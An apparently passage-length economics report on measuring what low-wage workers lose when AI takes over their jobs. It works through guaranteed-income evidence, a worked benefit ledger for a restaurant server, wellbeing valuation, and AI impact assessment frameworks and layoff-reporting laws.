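Proposals for a guaranteed income would give people whose work AI takes over a regular payment with no conditions, so the comparison is between having a job and having money without one. People often cite lottery winners as evidence that money is not enough. In the US and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed, 85% to 89% of winners kept working. Average prizes ranged from just under $400,000 to $7.2 million.

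Lottery winners' decisions to keep working are weaker evidence about the value of work than they first appear. Winners who keep working receive their wages on top of the prize, so they may be working partly for the money. Some prizes are also too small to live on. At a return of 4%, $400,000 provides $16,000 a year. Many Swedish winners used the money to cut their hours or take a few weeks of unpaid leave, and winners with rewarding jobs were more likely to stay in them.

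### What workers say they would accept

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asked a question closer to the situation of someone who has lost a job to AI. In June and July 2026, the polling organization More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults for him in the UK, the US, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind supported the survey, and Jacobs is affiliated with both the company and the University of Oxford.

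He asked the 7,106 respondents who had jobs what share of their salary they would need, as a guaranteed income, to quit. The offers began at 60% and rose in steps of 10 percentage points to 120%. Respondents would keep their health care, pension and paid leave benefits.

| Guaranteed income, as a share of salary | Workers who would quit |
|---|---|
| 80% | just over half |
| 90% | about 65% |
| 100% | about 75% |
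| 120% | 80% |

The remaining 20% would keep their jobs even at 120%. That share was about the same for low-, middle- and high-income households, but somewhat lower for blue-collar workers (17%) than for white-collar workers (21%). Household income can differ from a worker's own pay, since a low-paid server may have a well-paid partner.

Jacobs also sorted workers by what they valued most in a job. Of the 6,224 he could classify, 26% valued work mainly for pay and fringe benefits, 33% for purpose, learning or contributing to society, 23% for the company of others, and 17% for status. These shares also differed little by income.

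The 26% probably understates how much pay matters. About 2,000 of these workers gave two or three motives the same top rating, and Jacobs assigned each worker to the least common of those motives, which was usually not pay. Up to 58% of the classified workers could have rated pay at least as highly as anything else.

### The loss that remains after full wage replacement

Jacobs expresses the income at which a worker would be equally happy to work or to stop as

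T* = M + (N_W − N_NW) / α

where M is the worker's pay, N_W is the value of the non-monetary side of having the job, N_NW is the value of the same things without it, and α is how much the worker values an extra dollar. If a government pays exactly M to someone whose job has gone, the money is replaced and the remaining loss is

N_W − N_NW = β_I (I_W − I_NW) + β_C (C_W − C_NW) + β_S (S_W − S_NW)

The letters I, C and S stand for the meaning, company and status a person has with the job (W) or without it (NW). Each β is the weight the person gives to one of the three. Dividing the result by α converts it into money.

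Suppose the server values the restaurant job's meaning at $2,000 a year, its company at $1,500 and its status at $1,000. Without the job, the server would get $1,500 worth of meaning from volunteering, $1,500 worth of company from friends, and no status. That leaves a loss of $500 in meaning and $1,000 in status, or $1,500 in total. To make up for it, the server would need a guaranteed income of $31,500, or 105% of the old pay.

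The formula has no separate terms for the harms of a job or for free time, and either can be larger than the three benefits. If the server values the 1,500 hours regained each year at $6 an hour, that time is worth $9,000, and the income needed falls to $22,500, or 75% of pay.

Most of the survey answers look more like this second result. Someone who would quit for 100% of salary or less expects to be no worse off without the job if the money stays the same. By their own account, about three-quarters of these workers would be no worse off with full wage replacement, and many would gain. Jacobs concludes that guaranteed income may be necessary but is unlikely to be sufficient, which fits the minority who would refuse that income better than the majority who would accept it.

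Jacobs stresses that the answers are hypothetical. People who accepted may also have had different plans. Workers motivated by status accepted the lowest offers, and 55% of them said they would go on to other paid work or start a business, so quitting one job did not mean giving up work. Others who accepted 60%, the lowest offer, may have been willing to take less.

Because respondents would keep their fringe benefits, their answers don't measure what low-wage workers lose when they lose insurance. The question was also about salary, which a tipped worker could take to mean only the employer's wage. For the server, 100% of that wage is $18,000, or 60% of the job's cash income.

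The 20% figure also depends on the countries included. Nearly 29% of the Indian workers refused every offer, compared with 16% to 18% in the other three countries, but the Indian sample came from an online survey and consisted mostly of urban graduates.

### What people did when they received cash

Chan and colleagues left basic-income studies out of their review. The largest recent trials come from the United States. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on one run by the research organization OpenResearch. The trial gave 1,000 randomly chosen low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

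The larger payments lowered labor market participation by 3.9 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure. They did not find better jobs, even though they could afford to search for longer. Their wellbeing was higher only in the first year.

Other American trials differ on whether cash reduces employment. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, found that employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomized trials but fell by 3.2 points across the four largest. The larger trials are the better guide, since half of the 30 had 151 recipients or fewer. Dropout was also high, averaging 37% in the trials where it could be calculated.

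A German trial found larger and longer-lasting gains in wellbeing. It gave 107 people €1,200 a month for three years and compared them with 1,580 others. All were aged 21 to 40 and lived alone when the trial began. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) found in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* that the payments raised life satisfaction by 0.43 standard deviations, mental health by 0.31 and sense of purpose by 0.25. Eighteen months after the payments ended, a combined index of the three was still 0.36 standard deviations higher, almost the same as during the trial.

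The recipients mostly kept their jobs. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, found no fall in employment and could rule out a change of more than five percentage points. Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. Bohmann and colleagues think staying employed probably contributed to the gains in wellbeing. Susann Fiedler, who co-led the trial, said in WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026) that just having the option to leave changes how people experience their work.

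The German recipients had the money to themselves, while the American recipients lived in households of three on average. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that this, along with Germany's health insurance and social safety net, may explain why the German gains were larger and lasted longer.

These trials measure the effect of adding money to whatever job a person has, not of replacing a job with money. A payment that shrinks as a person earns more is closer to replacement, because working reduces it. *The employment effects of a means-tested guaranteed income policy* (Verlaat, Todeschini and Ramos) found that such a program reduced labor participation by 22%, with larger effects where the payment shrank faster. The Rohingya refugee experiment remains the closest test of work against equal pay without work. In that experiment, cash alone did much less for wellbeing than a paid job, but the refugees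 had few other ways to spend their time.

### Time the person wanted

Losing some hours of work can benefit someone who wanted fewer. The server works 30 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, at $20 an hour including tips. If AI ordering cuts that to 25 hours, pay falls by $5,000 a year. A server who wanted a 25-hour week at the same hourly pay values the 250 hours of free time at more than $5,000 and is better off. A colleague who wanted 35 hours values that time at less than $5,000 and is worse off. An assessor can ask workers how many hours they would choose at their current hourly pay, and should then check whether they would lose their health plan by working a shorter week.

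Research on mothers also shows how much preferences matter. In one study that Chan and colleagues cite, mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job were worse off than mothers who worked out of financial need but would rather have been at home. Extra time can also bring unwanted obligations. Occasionally looking after grandchildren tends to go with better mental health, but being their main carer can increase stress.

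Workers' plans for free time may be optimistic. In Jacobs's survey, 57% of respondents motivated by purpose said they would volunteer or care for others if a guaranteed income replaced their job. The American recipients of $1,000 a month spent no more time on childcare than the comparison group, though most were still working and had only an hour or two more free time each week.

### When losing a bad job is a gain

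Many low-wage jobs are tiring, unsafe or demeaning, and someone who leaves one but keeps the same income may well be better off. People staying in such jobs does not prove otherwise. A cook who puts up with cancelled shifts and a hot kitchen prefers the job to having no wage, but may still prefer having the same income and free time.

Evidence beyond Jacobs's survey also supports this argument. Chan and colleagues report that people from poorer backgrounds, or with physically demanding jobs that gave them little control, often gained a sense of purpose when they retired. Their sense of purpose should have fallen if low-wage work had provided most of the meaning in their lives. Unemployed people's wellbeing also improves when they reach retirement age, which suggests that part of the harm of unemployment comes from stigma. A respected form of income might remove that stigma.

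The argument depends on the income being equal, and for most displaced workers it is not. Unemployment benefits of $250 a week replace about 43% of the server's wages and tips, and they stop after 26 weeks. An equal payment would have to cover tips, meals and insurance for as long as the job would have lasted. It would also have to be secure. Chan and colleagues warn that people who depend on someone else for their income have less power to leave a bad arrangement. After a divorce past the age of 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average, compared with 21% for men, partly because more women gave up paid work to raise children.

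Workers in Jacobs's survey were considering an offer they could refuse, so their answers may overstate how much even a generous payment would help someone who loses a job to an AI system and has no choice. Also, 17% of blue-collar workers said they would refuse every offer, so some workers could be worse off even if workers gained on average.

On current evidence, an assessor should not assume that a low-wage worker who gets full replacement income still loses out overall. Most may well gain if the income is secure and they chose to leave the job. Without those two conditions, the evidence on unemployment is the better guide.

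### Evidence that would separate the cases

None of the trials above randomly assigned people who were losing a job to either a comparable job or the same income without one. A trial could do this by dividing workers whom employers are about to lay off into four groups:

| Group | Income | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Usual support | ordinary unemployment benefits | looking for a job |
| Income only | equal to the old pay, including tips and benefits | none required |
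| Comparable job | the same | a job like the old one |
| Choice | the same | the worker decides |

Comparing the second group with the third would show what the job itself is worth, and the fourth would show whether having a choice matters. Before the layoffs, researchers would need to record heat, shift notice and how managers treat workers. If the argument about bad jobs is right, people from the worst jobs should do better with income only than with a comparable job, while people from good jobs should not. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 people per group, more than most employers could provide. The trial should also last several years, because the American gains in wellbeing faded after the first year.

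An assessor at a single workplace can learn something from voluntary redundancy, which also gives workers some choice. Suppose a restaurant needs to cut four of its 20 jobs. It offers $2,000 to anyone willing to leave and raises the offer for everyone until four people accept, at $6,000. Workers actually accepted that amount, but their decision may reflect other job offers as well as how much they dislike the work. It is probably too low to compensate the 16 who stayed, since they turned it down.

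## How to add the benefits up without counting them twice

Once an assessor has chosen the comparison case, the loss is everything the worker got from the old job over some period minus everything the worker gets in the comparison case over the same period. Choosing prices for the benefits is harder, because several of the available prices cover more than one benefit.

### The ledger

The loss to one worker is

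loss = (W₀ + T₀ + K₀ + C₀ + S₀) − (W₁ + T₁ + K₁ + C₁ + S₁)

The 0 marks the old job and the 1 marks the comparison case. A negative result is a gain. The table defines the five terms and fills them in for the restaurant server's old job, using the tip, meal and schedule figures from earlier sections.

| Term | What it covers | How to price it | Server's old job, full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | The employer's wage, or unemployment benefit in its place | Dollars received | $18,000 |
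| T | Tips and other money from customers | Dollars received, including cash | $12,000 |
| K | Pay in kind, such as staff meals | The shop price or the spending it replaces (the assessor should state which) | $1,500 at the shop price |
| C | Fringe benefits and working conditions | For insurance, what the worker would otherwise pay; for conditions, willingness to pay | Up to $2,670 for shift swaps |
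| S | Social and psychological benefits, such as contacts, routine and company | Often no reliable price | Blank |

Harms go into C as negative amounts. If the server would give up $1,000 a year to avoid late nights, late nights add −$1,000 to C. An assessor without a price for S should leave it blank and say so beside the total, because a zero would mean that the companionship and routine were worth nothing.

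### A full year in the shop job

In version B of the running example, the server ends up in a shop job at $17 an hour with no tips, meals or shift swaps. The table adds one line of the ledger at a time.

| What the assessor counts | Old job | Shop job | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's wage | $18,000 | $25,500 | +$7,500 |
| Wage and tips | $30,000 | $25,500 | −$4,500 |
| Wage, tips and meals | $31,500 | $25,500 | −$6,000 |
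| Wage, tips, meals and shift swaps | $34,170 | $25,500 | −$8,670 |

Including tips turns a gain into a loss, and tips are also the line an assessor can measure best. The last two lines add $4,170, almost half of the final figure, and both are upper estimates for a typical server. A server who would otherwise bring a sandwich from home might value the meals at $1,000. If that server also never swaps shifts, they lose nothing when swapping ends, and their total loss is $5,500.

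Other benefits could shrink the loss further. If the shop job spares the server late nights that they would have paid $1,000 to avoid, the loss falls from $8,670 to $7,670. If the shop also pays $456 a month toward a health plan that the server would otherwise have bought alone, the loss falls to about $2,200. One fringe benefit can outweigh the meals and the swaps together, so an assessor should also count benefits that the old job lacked.

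### The first year, with six months out of work

The first year is much worse because the server has no job for half of it. Shift swaps have value only while a person works, so the table counts them for the six months the server works.

| | Old job | First year after losing it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's wage | $18,000 | $12,750 | $5,250 |
| Tips | $12,000 | none | $12,000 |
| Staff meals | $1,500 | none | $1,500 |
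| Shift swaps, for six months | up to $1,335 | none | up to $1,335 |
| Unemployment benefit | none | $6,500 | −$6,500 |
| Total | $32,835 | $19,250 | up to $13,585 |

If the old job would have lasted another three years, the server loses up to $30,925: $13,585 in the first year and $8,670 in each of the next two. Counting only the employer's wage, the server would appear to gain $9,750 over the same three years.

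The six months without work also give the server 750 hours of free time. In *Labor Supply and the Value of Non-Work Time*, Mas and Pallais (2019) offered job applicants randomly chosen combinations of wages and hours. They estimated that for unemployed applicants, the leisure and housework given up for a full-time job are worth 60% of the after-tax value of what the worker would produce. If we use the server's $20 an hour as that value, the free time is worth $12 an hour, or $9,000 in total. Subtracting this reduces the first-year loss to about $4,600.

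That figure puts a value on the free time that comes with unemployment but leaves out the loss of routine and social standing, which most people who lose a job feel keenly. Studies of life satisfaction include the effects of both the free time and these losses.

### What a life-satisfaction effect already includes

The UK Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* values a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a 0-to-10 scale and lasting one year, at £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000 in 2019 prices. A change that lasts six months is worth half as much.

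HM Treasury's guidance applies this price to a young person who moves from unemployment into a minimum-wage job. The job pays £17,056 a year and ends £6,600 of welfare payments, a net gain of £10,456. Being in work also raises life satisfaction by 0.46 points, worth £5,980. The guidance adds the two gains, for a total of £16,436 before any weighting for low income. It can add them because the study behind the 0.46 compared people with the same income, so the effect excludes the wage. If a study compares people before and after a layoff without adjusting for income, the fall in life satisfaction includes the effect of losing the money, and adding the lost wage would count that loss twice.

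With income held fixed, the 0.46 points cover the whole remaining difference between having a job and not having one, including routine, company, purpose, status and free time. For the server's six months, this comes to £2,990, or about $3,900 at $1.30 to the pound, which raises the first-year loss to about $17,500. The assessor cannot then subtract the $9,000 of free time or add a separate amount for lost company, because the 0.46 already reflects both the extra free time unemployed people have and the company they lose.

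The estimate is about $4,600 if the assessor values the free time and $17,500 if the assessor values life satisfaction. The second estimate is better for someone who did not choose to leave their job, because it is based on how unemployed people rate their lives.

Health effects can also be counted twice. HM Treasury's guidance warns against adding the value of better health to a wellbeing effect that already reflects it. Double counting can also occur when one effect follows another. In the guidance's example, volunteering raises wellbeing during a program and later helps people find jobs. HM Treasury counts the volunteering effect only during the program, because the wellbeing gain from having a job covers the later years.

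The £13,000 is much less certain than its official range suggests. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) explains that the lower end matches the value the government already places on a year of healthy life, while the upper end comes from research on what people would pay for higher life satisfaction. Another method calculates the value from how much life satisfaction rises with income. If a 1% raise, which is £280 for someone on £28,000 a year, adds 0.0035 points, a full point is worth £80,000. If it adds 0.017 points, a full point is worth about £16,500. HM Treasury considered estimates at both levels. At £80,000 a point, the wellbeing the server loses in six months without work would be worth £18,400, more than all the other lines in the ledger together.

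The price has not changed since 2021. In June 2026 a member of parliament asked the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, whether she would update the guidance. According to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), she replied that the new edition of the government's main appraisal manual, published in February, had reaffirmed the importance of wellbeing. An assessor outside Britain can use the £13,000 to test how much the total depends on wellbeing, but should report the result with its range and separately from the cash amounts.

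### Prices for a whole job

Some methods put a price on an entire job or employer. In Jacobs's survey, workers named the guaranteed income that would persuade them to quit. Someone weighing that offer considers the coworkers, the routine, the late nights and the free time together, so the amount they name replaces S and the working conditions in C. Adding $1,500 for lost companionship would count it twice. Fringe benefits still need their own entry because respondents would have kept them after quitting.

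The same survey shows how much such a price can depend on assumptions. The workers who accepted an offer wanted 76% of their salary on average, but a fifth of workers refused every offer, and nobody knows what they would have accepted. Jacobs calculates that the average for all workers is 87% if that fifth would have quit for 130%, and about 101% if they would have held out for 200%. The average worker would therefore give up the job for less than it pays under the first assumption, but would need slightly more than it pays under the second.

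The value a worker places on a particular employer can also cover several benefits at once. In *Firm Pay, Amenities, and Inequality*, Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2026) asked German workers to choose between hypothetical offers, with randomly chosen wages, from specific firms they might realistically apply to. A worker who would take less to join one firm may be thinking of its schedules, its managers or friends who work there. The result is useful for comparing two employers, but an assessor should not add a separate value for schedules, because the result may already include it.

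Separate prices can overlap too, even when each covers one feature. Maestas and colleagues valued nine features of a job. The best versions of all nine add up to 77% of pay if an assessor simply sums them, but the researchers' own figure for the whole set is 56%. The gap arises because each feature takes a share of the pay that is left. If two features are each worth 20% of pay, a worker who gives up 20% for the first has 80% left, and the second costs 20% of that, or 16%. Together they are worth 36%:

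1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.36

When the researchers also allowed each feature's value to depend on the others, the total fell to 53%. They also counted only one version of each feature, because a job can't have two at once. For example, they didn't add the value of moderate physical activity (14.9% of pay compared with heavy work) to the value of mostly sitting (12%).

Workers' answers may not add up either. *Preference Elicitation Methods and Equivalent Income* (2026), a review of ways to ask people what they value, describes studies in which people offer no more for a large improvement than for a small one. A server might say $1,000 for the shift swaps alone, and also $1,000 for the swaps, the meals and a considerate manager together. An assessor who asks about each benefit separately should therefore also ask about the whole set and check the sum against that answer. Some people also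 answer zero in protest because they object to the idea of paying, a known problem that the review discusses. A server who thinks a free meal simply comes with the job might do this, and the assessor should record that answer as missing, not as zero.

### Whose value to use

The extra pay for night cleaners in the earlier example understated how much most of them disliked nights, because it reflected only the marginal worker's preferences. The same problem affects the price of a whole job. Suppose a kitchen employs ten cooks. For the first, the job is no better than the next best option. For the second it is better by $1,000 a year, and so on up to $9,000 for the tenth. If the kitchen closes, the first cook, the marginal worker, loses nothing, but the ten cooks lose an average of $4,500 a year. Prices that researchers infer from marginal workers, as Caldwell and colleagues do, can therefore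 miss much of what a group of displaced workers loses.

Reporting how many workers lose how much is safer than reporting one average. In the call-center experiment by Mas and Pallais, the average applicant put no value on flexible hours. But Equitable Growth's *Are employees willing to forgo pay for better work schedules?* reports that a quarter of applicants would give up at least 14% of their pay to work from home, which is $4,200 on a salary of $30,000 a year. If software ends an arrangement that mostly these people use, the average for the whole staff understates the loss.

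A more serious problem is that poor people can afford to give up less pay for good conditions. Maestas and colleagues found that the lowest-paid fifth of workers valued the full set of good conditions at 47.9% of their wage, compared with 61.4% for the highest-paid fifth. The lowest fifth earned at most $12.50 an hour and the highest more than $38.18. At those wages, the conditions are worth about $6 and $23 an hour. Adding up losses in dollars would therefore count a low-paid worker's loss of these conditions as about a quarter of a high-paid worker's, even if it did as much damage to the low-paid worker's life.

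Governments sometimes correct for this by giving more weight to money that goes to poorer households. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the appraisal manual that Reeves mentioned, uses

weight = (national median income / median income of the group)^1.3

with household incomes adjusted for household size. A group with half the national median gets a weight of about 2.5, so a loss of $8,670 counts as about $21,300. If the incomes of the two workers above differed as much as their wages, these weights would cancel the gap, and the low-paid worker's loss would count about 9% more than the other's. The exponent of 1.3 is itself an estimate, and HM Treasury requires appraisers to show the unweighted figures as well. The formula also uses household income, so a low-paid server married to a surgeon would get a small weight.

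### One money figure

The most complete way to put a worker's situation into one number is equivalent income. It is a form of money-metric welfare, a person's situation expressed as the income that would leave them equally well off. The formula is

equivalent income = actual income − willingness to pay to reach the reference level

The reference level is a fixed standard for everything other than income, usually the best possible one, such as perfect health or full control over one's hours.

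The server's old job provided $31,500 in wages, tips and meals. If being able to swap shifts is as good as setting one's own hours, which is the generous assumption behind the $2,670, the old job already meets the reference level and the equivalent income is $31,500. In the shop, the server earns $25,500 and would pay $2,670 to have that control again, so the equivalent income is $22,830. Equivalent income therefore falls by $8,670, the same as in the ledger.

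The choice of reference level matters when an assessor compares people. Suppose two shop workers both earn $25,500 on a fixed rota. One would pay $4,000 a year to set her own hours, and the other would pay nothing. If the reference level is full control over hours, the first has an equivalent income of $21,500 and counts as worse off. If it is a fixed rota, both have an equivalent income of $25,500. *Preference Elicitation Methods and Equivalent Income* treats this as an ethical choice that can't be settled with data.

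Equivalent income can change conclusions about whole countries. Decancq and Schokkaert applied it to Europe with survey data from 2008 and 2010, and growth in wellbeing looked very different once they included parts of life other than income and gave more weight to the worse off. The method is hard to apply to a single workplace, though, because it requires every worker's preferences, and a mistake in one of them can't be seen in the total.

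HM Treasury tells its appraisers that no single summary figure is enough. For benefits without a price, it suggests calculating a switching value, the amount at which the decision would change. Suppose the restaurant saves $12,000 a year by replacing the server, and the server's priced losses are $8,670. Ignoring effects on customers, the unpriced benefits would have to be worth more than $3,330 a year for the server's total loss to exceed the saving. The assessor can then judge whether that is plausible for this server without putting an exact price on company or routine.

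### Separate indicators, or accounts of time and wellbeing

A table of separate indicators avoids prices. For the server, it would list 26 weeks without work, $4,500 less cash a year after that, 250 fewer meals, and no say over hours. Each entry remains as reliable as its source, and readers can see which losses a payment would compensate for. But the table does not show whether a better health plan makes up for the lost meals. Readers have to judge that themselves, and an employer and a union may judge it very differently.

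Wellbeing accounts use a single unit, life satisfaction, instead of money. The server's six months out of work lowered life satisfaction by 0.23 points over a year, besides the effect of the lost income. The unit works well for comparing ways to help people. In an invented example from HM Treasury, one support program costs £2,000 a person and another costs £550. Raising life satisfaction by one point for a year costs about £3,200 with the first and £1,000 with the second. The method suits choices that affect little besides wellbeing, so it is a poor fit for the server's case, which is largely about money.

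A time account lists the hours a person spends on each activity and how they feel during them. It could show a change that the other methods barely detect, such as a server in version A spending ten fewer hours a week talking to customers and ten more carrying plates. HM Treasury has no standard way to convert ratings of these feelings into money, so the ratings need a separate column.

For most workplaces, the best report would give a money total for wages, tips, insurance and meals, and list everything else separately. An equivalent income or a wellbeing effect converted into money can then show how much the total would change if it included those other benefits.

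### What GDP records

Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up the goods and services a country produces, mostly at market prices. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* (2026) notes that GDP leaves out unpaid work at home, such as caring for children, and can rise after accidents because of spending on repairs. In the server's case, GDP can stay the same or even move in the wrong direction.

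| What happens | GDP | The server |
|---|---|---|
| Software takes the orders, and the restaurant sells the same food at the same price | No change: wages become profit and software fees | Loses $9,000 in wages over six months |
| Customers spend their former tips on something else | No change | Loses $6,000 over six months |
| The server buys a $6 lunch in place of a staff meal that the accounts value at $3 | Rises by $750 a year | Pays $1,500 a year |
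| Shift swaps end | No change | Loses up to $2,670 a year |
| The server stays home with a child and stops paying a sitter $3,000 | Falls by $3,000 | Saves $3,000 |

The first row assumes that the software company is in the same country. National accounts record part of the change, as lower employee compensation and higher profits, but only for whole industries. The server's new output in the shop also adds to GDP, which can make the move look like progress.

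### Consumers' unpriced gains

Economists already count some benefits of AI that GDP misses. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked representative samples of US adults who use AI whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for one of seven randomly assigned amounts between $1 and $500. The average user would need $124.50, up from $98 in 2025. With 115 million users, this comes to $172 billion a year. The researchers call this consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab put it at $183 billion by July 2026.

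Users' valuations vary widely around the average. Half of users would give up the tools for about $11 a month, while 12% refused even $500. Multiplying $11 by the number of users gives about $16 billion, so most of the total comes from a minority who value AI highly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say theirs is not a full welfare analysis. It leaves out producers' gains and side effects such as lost expertise.

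A worker's job rent, the value of the job beyond that of the next best option, is the counterpart of consumer surplus. An assessment is lopsided if it adds consumers' unpriced gains but counts only wages for workers. It can also be lopsided if it values the two groups' benefits by asking different questions. The AI study measured how much people would have to receive to give something up, on the grounds that they already have it. Most estimates for working conditions measure how much pay people would sacrifice, which is usually a smaller amount, since nobody can sacrifice more pay than they have. But the server already has the shift swaps, so by the same argument they should be valued at what the server would have to receive to give them up. If that is twice the pay the server would sacrifice to keep them, the yearly loss in the shop job rises from $8,670 to $11,340.

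Assessors can test for this by asking both groups the same question. They could ask 200 servers whether they would give up staff meals and shift swaps for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum, using the amounts and $500 limit from the AI study, and report the average and median for both groups. Measuring both sides the same way may not change which is larger. It would take about 21 million workers in the server's position to lose $183 billion a year. But that $183 billion is the value of chatbots, not of restaurant ordering systems, and most of it goes to people who will never meet the server.

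Some of the consumer total is a benefit to workers. Almost half the users in the March 2026 survey used AI for work, and they valued it more than otherwise similar users did. An assessor who has already counted easier work as a better working condition under C would count that gain twice by adding the consumer total.

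## What to add to an AI impact assessment

An AI impact assessment is a structured review of how an AI system affects, or is likely to affect, people. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, noted that AI developers had no established way to assess effects on inequality or job quality. It and others have since published frameworks that cover some working conditions well but tend to omit tips and pay in kind.

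### What existing frameworks cover

Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023) lists 10 signs of opportunity and 18 signs of risk, and the assessor marks each one as present unless its likelihood is zero. The risks include less predictable schedules, shorter breaks, detailed monitoring, and fewer chances to be mentored. The assessor then records which groups of workers gain or lose, and repeats the exercise for the employer's suppliers, competitors, and customers.

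A restaurant using this list for version A of the running example, in which AI ordering cuts the server's tips by a quarter, would probably mark the loss of core tasks as a risk. But none of the 28 signs is specifically about tips or pay in kind. One sign of opportunity is that workers' share of the organization's revenue grows or holds steady. That share counts only the employer's spending on wages and benefits, so if sales and wages stay the same, the restaurant could record an opportunity while the server loses $3,000 a year. The guidelines also define impact by the number and quality of formal-sector jobs, which leaves out a dishwasher who works for cash.

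In its guidelines, Partnership on AI strongly opposes calculating a "net benefit", because the people who gain from an AI system are usually not the people it harms. This objection applies to offsetting one server's loss with another's gain, or with the restaurant's profit. The ledger in the previous section compares gains and losses for one worker at a time, and a server can reasonably weigh a better health plan against lost meals. An assessor can use the ledger and still follow the guidelines by calculating a total for each worker, then reporting how many workers lost and how many gained.

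The Institute for the Future of Work's *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, partly funded by the UK's data protection regulator, is meant to help employers and engineers involve workers in designing and introducing AI systems. The institute's *AI at work* defines good work to include fair pay and conditions, dignity, autonomy, support for developing one's talents, and a sense of community. This definition covers more of the social side of a job than most frameworks do. The institute's version of the assessment for union representatives, *GWAIA* (2024), includes guidance on using the process in collective bargaining.

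Government frameworks are less useful here. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire for federal departments that automate decisions about people, assigns each system one of four impact levels. Its coverage of economic interests is mostly limited to the people a decision is about, not the staff whose jobs change. The European Union's AI Act requires public bodies and some companies to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. Most restaurants would fall outside this requirement. The Act also requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work. Software that monitors staff can count as high-risk, but an ordering tablet usually would not. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027.

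| Framework | Which of the four groups of benefits it covers | Who answers | Are workers asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI's guidelines | Working conditions and some social benefits | AI developers and employers | Yes, including people who may look for such work later |
| Good Work assessment | Working conditions and some social benefits | Employers and engineers | Yes, with their representatives |
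| Canada's questionnaire | None by name | Federal departments | Not as a main source |
| EU rights assessment | None by name | Public bodies and some companies | Not required |
| EU notice to workers | None | Employers | No, employers only have to inform them |
| US layoff reports | None | Employers | No |

### Reports on AI layoffs

US lawmakers have focused on layoffs. Three states require employers to disclose when AI causes them, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). A California law signed on September 30, 2026 requires extra disclosures when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. It leaves the size thresholds and the 60-day notice period unchanged, according to the law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

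New York's legislature passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). In August, the sponsors were still asking the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). In Congress, a bill by Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would require major companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). The reports would cover layoffs, hiring, retraining and positions left unfilled because of AI (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*). Counting unfilled positions would help measure losses that layoff figures miss, such as when a family restaurant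 never hires a server because it has an AI host.

Giella cites a count by the firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas in which employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts (21% of the total) in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 a year earlier. The count relies on the reasons employers give, so part of the rise could come from greater willingness to mention AI.

Layoff reports would leave out version A, since nobody lost a job, and would count one job for version B, in which the server lost theirs. The reports would be more informative if they added the average tips of the workers laid off and the number of them enrolled in the company's health plan. Employers have both figures in their payroll records, although the tips would omit unreported cash.

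### What the American Job Quality Study measures

The American Job Quality Study shows how much a survey can cover beyond wages. Its 2025 wave had 18,429 respondents, and its 2026 wave had 17,874 (Peck 2026, *A majority of Americans have low-quality jobs*). More than 11,000 people answered both times, so researchers can see how a person's job changed over a year. A third wave will follow in 2027, according to the Upjohn Institute's *About the AJQS*.

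Upjohn Institute's *The American Job Quality Study (AJQS) 2025 Questionnaire and Constructed Variables* (2026) contains questions about how far ahead people know their schedule, the most and fewest hours they worked in a week over the past month, paid leave, the source of their health insurance, injuries, harassment, respect, belonging, mentoring and monitoring. Workers also rate how much influence they have over new technology, including AI, and how much they should have. Jobs for the Future reported in 2025 that 55% of employees had less say over technology than they thought they should. Workers can also report that they work "on an informal or cash basis", which makes the study useful for jobs that employers' reports omit.

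The questionnaire has no questions about staff meals, discounts or contacts, and it includes tips only as part of total monthly earnings. Respondents choose from wide earnings bands. The server earns $2,500 a month in the original job, $2,250 after AI ordering, and $2,125 in the shop. All three amounts fall in the $2,001 to $3,000 band, so the study would show no change in pay.

It would also miss the six months without work, because only people who had worked for pay in the previous seven days could take part. An assessor can copy the questions but should ask for exact amounts and include people who have left their jobs.

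### A procedure in six steps

1. List the benefits with workers. The assessor meets people from each role and shift, without managers, and goes through the four groups of benefits as well as the harms. Someone who left recently may speak more freely than current staff. Partnership on AI recommends particular effort to include the people with the least authority, so a hotel should talk to its night cleaners as well as its supervisors.

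2. Record a baseline before the system arrives. At least four weeks of tips, sales, rotas and hours, along with answers to the questions below, will usually be enough. The assessor should also ask workers for a personal phone number or email address, since a work account stops working when the job ends. If the system is already in place, old rotas and sales records are more reliable than memory.

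3. Survey leavers as well as stayers. The Shift Project has a model for both. The questionnaire in The Shift Project's *Fall 2025 National Instrument* (2026) is for current and recent frontline workers at large retail and food-service chains, whom the researchers reach through Facebook advertisements. The Shift Project's *Fall 2025 Reinterview Instrument* (2026) is for contacting earlier respondents again.

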